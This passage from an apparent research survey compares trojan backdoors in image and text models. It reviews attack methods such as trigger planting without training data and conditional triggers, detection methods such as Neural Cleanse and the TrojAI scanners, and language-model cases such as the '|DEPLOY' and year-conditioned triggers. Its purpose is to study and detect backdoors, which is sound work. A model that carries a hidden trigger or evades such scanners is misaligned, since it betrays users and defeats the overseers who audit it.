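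The trojan partly survived retraining for Swedish signs. The retrained network was 61.6% accurate on signs with the sticker and 74.9% accurate on signs without it. A network that started from an untampered model scored 70.2% and 72.7%, respectively. Amplifying the neurons that responded to the trigger lowered the trojaned network's accuracy to 45.1% on signs with the sticker, but also to 68.3% on ordinary signs.

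The Swedish retraining was an easier test of whether a trojan survives than Kurita and colleagues' test on BERT, because it left the convolutional layers, which pick out visual features, exactly as the attacker had made them. It also replaced the list of labels, so the trojan could cause mistakes but could no longer force a particular label.

### A trojan without the training data

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, considered an attacker who has a finished model but none of its training data. The attacker tailors the trigger to the model by adjusting a small part of the input until a chosen internal neuron responds strongly. For each possible label, the attacker then adjusts inputs until the model confidently assigns them that label. These inputs substitute for the training data, and the attacker retrains part of the model on them with and without the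 trigger.

The table shows results for four of the five models they attacked. "Outside data" means inputs from a collection other than the one that came with the model.

| Task | Trigger | Loss of ordinary accuracy | Attacker's answer, original data | Attacker's answer, outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising faces | Patch covering 7% of the image | 2.6 points | 95.5% | 100% |
| Recognising spoken numbers | Noise in 10% of the recording | 3.0 points | 100% | 100% |
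| Estimating age from a face | Patch covering 7% of the image | 0.2 points | 100% | 100% |
| Judging a sentence's attitude | 5 words out of 64 | 3.5 points | 90.8% | 88.6% |

The sentence classifier had the lowest success rates and lost the most accuracy, but these figures are hard to compare with the others. The attacker wanted the answer "positive", and Liu and colleagues counted every triggered sentence with that answer as a success, even if the sentence was already positive without the trigger. If half the sentences were positive, an untampered classifier that ignored the trigger would have a success rate of about 50%.

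Most text studies measure attack success only on sentences whose correct label is not the attacker's. We can estimate that rate here by assuming equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. If the trojaned classifier got every positive sentence right, it must have misjudged 81.6% of the negative ones, since (100 + 81.6) / 2 = 90.8. If it got some positive sentences wrong, it must have misjudged more of the negative ones, so the true figure is probably between 82% and 91%. Counting inputs that already have the attacker's label hardly affects the face recogniser's rate, because it has thousands of possible answers.

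The 88.6% for outside data is even harder to interpret. Those sentences came from a collection of questions, which mostly express no attitude, so labeling them "positive" is not clearly a mistake. Liu and colleagues do not report how the untampered classifier classified sentences containing the trigger.

The paper also gives 75.5% as the untampered sentence classifier's accuracy, but this is probably the trojaned classifier's accuracy. In a later test, another trojaned version scored 79.3%, which the paper describes as 0.3 points better than the original. This means the original scored 79.0%, and subtracting the 3.5-point loss gives 75.5%.

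### Adjusting a pixel and replacing a word

An attacker can make an image trigger gradually fainter. When Liu and colleagues made a square stamp on face images more transparent, its success rate fell from 98.8% for a solid stamp to 86.8% at 30% transparency, 59.2% at 50% and 36.2% at 70%. On faces from outside the original collection, the 70% transparent stamp still worked 91.0% of the time. A text attacker cannot fade a word this way. They can choose a less conspicuous word or insert fewer copies, but these are much coarser adjustments.

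Continuous pixel values also help the defender. Let $L$ be a loss that is low when the model gives a suspected answer. Gradient search changes each pixel value $p$ by a small step:

$$
p \leftarrow p - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial p}
$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, the gradient is −2 and $\eta$ is 0.05. The new value is 0.60, a slightly lighter grey, and the result is still a valid image. The search can adjust every pixel like this at once and repeat the process thousands of times.

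Suppose that a model represents each token by a single number, and that the only tokens near 0.5 are at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The same step moves the search from 0.5 to 0.6, where there is no token. The nearest token is at 0.5, so the search returns to where it started. It could jump to 0.9 instead, but a gradient measured at 0.5 doesn't reliably predict what happens that far away. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the gaps between tokens cause the same problem. PICCOLO and DBS, the Purdue team's text detectors, avoid it by blending tokens, but they still have to convert the blend back into real words.

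Reese and colleagues describe TIJO, a method that searches for triggers in both the image and text inputs of a single model. The tested models answered questions about pictures, and the trojan activated only if one trigger was in the picture and another was in the question. TIJO used gradient steps to find the visual trigger and word replacement to find the text trigger, and it had to account for the two searches converging at different speeds. Even the visual search could not work directly on pixels, because a separate object detector had already turned the picture into a list of features. TIJO raised the detection AUC on these models from 0.6 to 0.92.

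### Neural Cleanse meets a vocabulary

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, used gradient search to test whether an image classifier has a trojan. They reasoned that if a trigger exists, a small patch should be enough to move images of every other class into the attacker's class, while moving them all into any other class should take a larger change. They describe a candidate patch by its colours $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets how strongly the patch covers each pixel. For each label $y_t$, they look for the patch that minimises

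$$
\ell\big(y_t,\, f(x')\big) + \lambda \lvert m \rvert, \qquad x' = (1-m) \odot x + m \odot \Delta
$$

over a set of clean images $x$. The loss $\ell$ is low when the classifier $f$ gives the label $y_t$, $\lvert m \rvert$ is the size of the patch, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. They adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the patch works on more than 99% of the images.

This gives one patch size $s_i$ for each label $i$. The anomaly index then measures how unusual each size is:

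$$
a_i = \frac{\lvert s_i - \text{median}(s) \rvert}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}
$$

where MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. A label is suspicious if its patch is unusually small and its index is above 2. For example, if the median size is 100 pixels, the MAD is 15 and one label needs only 16 pixels, that label's index is 84 / 22.2, or about 3.8.

Wang and colleagues tested six trojaned models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. The method flagged the correct target label in every trojaned model, but in one face recogniser with 1,283 labels it also wrongly flagged 23 other labels.

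In the four models with triggers like Gu and colleagues', the recovered patch was in the right place and looked roughly like the original. In the two models from Liu and colleagues, it was in a different place and about 6 to 11 times smaller than the original. So gradient search can find a substitute for the planted trigger in images too, as it did in *ToxScreen*. The substitutes were still useful because they activated the same neurons as the originals and could be used to identify the correct target label.

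Searching for the smallest trigger works less well for text than for images. An image patch can shrink one pixel at a time, but a phrase can only shrink by whole words. The shortest phrase that makes a model classify a review as positive might be one planted word or one ordinary word like "delicious", so a defender often cannot tell a trojan from a natural weakness by length alone.

The outlier test also needs more than two labels, but many text classifiers have only two, such as positive and negative. If the smallest changes for these labels have sizes $a$ and $b$, the median lies halfway between them, so both are the same distance from it and the MAD equals that distance. The index is then 1 / 1.4826, or about 0.67, for both labels, no matter how far apart $a$ and $b$ are, so Neural Cleanse could never flag a two-class model. T-Miner avoids this by comparing suspicious phrases with random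 phrases rather than comparing labels.

A language model that generates free text has no fixed list of labels to test. Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per label on the face recogniser with 1,283 labels, or 5.2 hours for all of them. At that speed, testing each token in a 32,000-token vocabulary as a possible one-token output would take more than five days. There are about $10^{45}$ possible ten-token outputs. BAIT avoids most of this search by using the model to complete its own hidden output, but this works only if that output is fairly fixed.

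Image models have a similar problem when their outputs become more complex. TrojAI included object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each thing they find. According to Reese and colleagues, a trigger could delete a box, add a false one, move one or change its label. In one example, the model missed a zebra with a patch on it but still found the other zebras. Existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, took an average of 50 hours per model, but TrojAI allowed 10 minutes. The Purdue team's ODSCAN concentrated on the most promising boxes and finished in a few hundred seconds. On 594 object detectors, its average accuracy was 0.94, compared with 0.61 for scanners adapted from image classification. The size of the output space therefore accounts for some of the difficulty with language models.

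### Colour filters and writing styles

Some of TrojAI's image triggers changed the whole picture, for instance by giving it a sepia tone. Reese and colleagues call these "Instagram triggers" and note that they defeat detectors that look for a compact patch. The closest equivalent in text is a writing style, which also affects the whole input, but TrojAI did not test text triggers of this kind.

An image filter used as a trojan trigger is easier to search for than a writing style used as one. A simple colour filter computes each pixel's new red, green and blue values from the old ones using the same 12 numbers throughout the image, and gradient search can adjust those numbers. The filter also leaves the objects in the picture recognisable. Nobody has a similarly short formula for rewriting a sentence in biblical style, and the rewriting may change its meaning.

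FeatureRE, another method from the Purdue team, detects both kinds of trigger by searching the network's internal features as well as the image's pixels. It identified trojaned image models with 93% accuracy in tests across several datasets and types of attack. No comparable search exists yet for the style triggers used on text.

### Triggers that depend on class, place or colour

TrojAI's image triggers, usually coloured polygons, often worked only under a further condition. For example, a class-conditional trigger might change the label of one type of traffic sign but not others. An image model could contain up to four such triggers, each with its own source and target class. To train a model to respond to a trigger only on its source class, the organisers also put the polygon on signs of other classes and kept their correct labels. TrojanLM's training data similarly included text with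 only one of the two trigger words.

Most of these conditions have a counterpart in text, though not always within TrojAI.

| When the image trigger works | Closest counterpart in text |
|---|---|
| Only on objects of one class | A phrase that changes the answer for only one of three classes, which T-Miner's designers tested |
| Only in one part of the image | A phrase that works only in the first half of a text, from TrojAI's January 2022 round |
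| Only in one colour | A phrase that works with the year 2027 but not 2026, from *ToxScreen* |
| As a filter over the whole image | A writing style or sentence structure, from studies outside TrojAI |

Colour has the loosest counterpart in text. A red polygon and a blue one can have the same shape, and the model has to respond to one and ignore the other. Words have no property that an attacker can vary quite so independently, but changing one detail of a phrase similarly tests whether a model can tell near-identical triggers apart.

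Neural Cleanse looks for a patch that works on images of every class, so it can miss a conditional trigger, such as a patch that affects only stop signs. Wang and colleagues recognise that an attacker might limit a trigger this way to avoid detection, and they propose a modified test. The equivalent in text is to search for a phrase separately for each pair of source and target classes, which soon requires a lot of computation as the number of classes grows.

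### Stickers, typed words and memory

Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it. Their trojaned network classified the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph shows that a physical trigger can work, but not how often it would work in bad light or from a moving car.

Physical triggers vary in apparent size and angle, which seems to affect how a network learns them. In the digit classifiers, the trigger always had the same size and position, and some filters in the first layer responded specifically to it. The traffic-sign networks had no such filters. Gu and colleagues suggest that these networks built up a trigger detector over several layers because the signs appeared at many scales and angles. Near the end of the convolutional layers, they found three groups of neurons that were active only when the sticker was present.

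A typed trigger usually reaches the model as the same tokens each time, so a text trojan does not need to tolerate variation in how its trigger looks, as an image trojan does. But a sticker that triggers an image trojan can be easier to deliver, because the attacker can put it on a public road sign and wait for a car to pass.

The fifth model that Liu and colleagues attacked steered a car in a simulator, and its trigger was a roadside billboard. When the billboard was in sight, the steering error (sum of squares) rose from 0.018 to 0.393, and the car turned right and eventually left the track. A mistake like this can do lasting harm even if the network returns to normal once the billboard is out of view.

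By contrast, Yang, Iyer and colleagues' LSTM agent stored the trigger's effect in the network itself. That trigger was also visual, so a lasting response depends on whether the model carries information forward, not on whether its input is text.

### Moving a detector from one domain to another

TrojAI's organisers found that detection techniques that work well on images often fail on text, and vice versa. Reese and colleagues attribute this to differences in the data and model structure. The general idea behind a technique often carried over, but the teams had to do significant work to adapt it.

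The table shows the range of AUC scores that three teams achieved with trigger inversion. It leaves out the rounds on large language models.

| Team | Image classification, 2020–2022 | Object detection, 2022–2023 | Text, 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue | 0.90–0.92 | 0.93–0.96 | 0.92–0.94 |
| Indiana | 0.61–0.71 | – | 0.75–0.95 |
| SRI | 0.86–0.93 | – | 0.85 |

Purdue's steady scores came from a series of different programs rather than a single detector. K-Arm searched for image patches and chose which label to work on next by how quickly that label's patch was shrinking. PICCOLO and DBS searched over words, ODSCAN over patches and boxes, and BAIT over hidden outputs. These programs share a general approach but differ in what they search for and how they judge the result.

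Text scores were not generally lower than image scores, even though gradient search is simpler with pixels. This may be partly because the image rounds used more varied triggers, including filters, while the text triggers were fixed words and phrases. Pixel searches also easily find patterns that fool a clean model, which leads to false alarms.

More general methods exist, but they seem somewhat less accurate. Reese and colleagues describe an input filter from the company Peraton that applies small disturbances to an input and checks whether the model responds as it does to clean data. The filter can work with any type of data or network, but it became more accurate when its designers made assumptions about the data and the trigger, such as that an image trigger would be a colour filter and not a polygon.

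### Accidental triggers in both domains

The same conditional rule defines a trojan in images and in text, and researchers in both fields measure attack success, clean accuracy and the poisoning rate.

Trojans in both domains also respond to more than the exact trigger. Wang and colleagues tested a digit classifier whose trigger was a square of 16 pixels, and their search found a slightly smaller patch that worked at least as well. They suggest that a network may not learn the exact shape and colour of its trigger. Some text models likewise responded to inexact triggers, such as "|DEPLOY" or a few words of a trigger sentence.

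Clean image models have accidental triggers, just as the word "delicious" can sway a clean classifier of restaurant reviews. Purdue's Ex-Ray tries to separate these from planted triggers by comparing them with the normal differences between two classes. If two people differed only in their noses, for example, swapping the noses in their photographs would swap the classifier's answers. Ex-Ray finds the internal features that have this effect and treats a suspicious patch as natural if it relies on the same ones. Reese and colleagues report that this improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%. The same comparison might help with text, where a planted phrase about meatballs should rely on different features from a word of praise.

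Like Azizi and colleagues, Wang and colleagues see some value in their false alarms, because these reveal labels that are easier to attack.

### Why the success rates are not comparable

The digit trojan worked more than 99.9% of the time, and Dai and Chen's film-review trojan worked about 95% of the time with 1% poisoning. This does not show that images are easier to trojan, because Gu and colleagues report that their digit attack succeeded with 10% of the training set poisoned. The digits were also tiny, uniform images with an empty corner for the trigger, while the film reviews varied much more. Souly and colleagues' attack with 250 documents made a model write gibberish, which is a different task from making it choose a particular wrong label, so it does not show that text needs less poison.

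The number of possible answers also affects the measured success rate. If a tester counts all inputs, a clean model that ignores the trigger will give the attacker's answer about half the time in a balanced two-class test, but only about one time in 2,600 in a face recogniser with 2,622 equally common labels. Some studies count any wrong answer as a success, as Gu and colleagues did with their random labels, while others require a specific one.

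The four success rates from Liu and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison, because the same team used the same general method on images, sound and text. But their sentence classifier had 3 layers and about 19,500 neurons, while their face recogniser had 38 layers and more than 15 million. The gap between 90.8% and 95.5% could be due to differences in data type, network size, trigger or number of labels.
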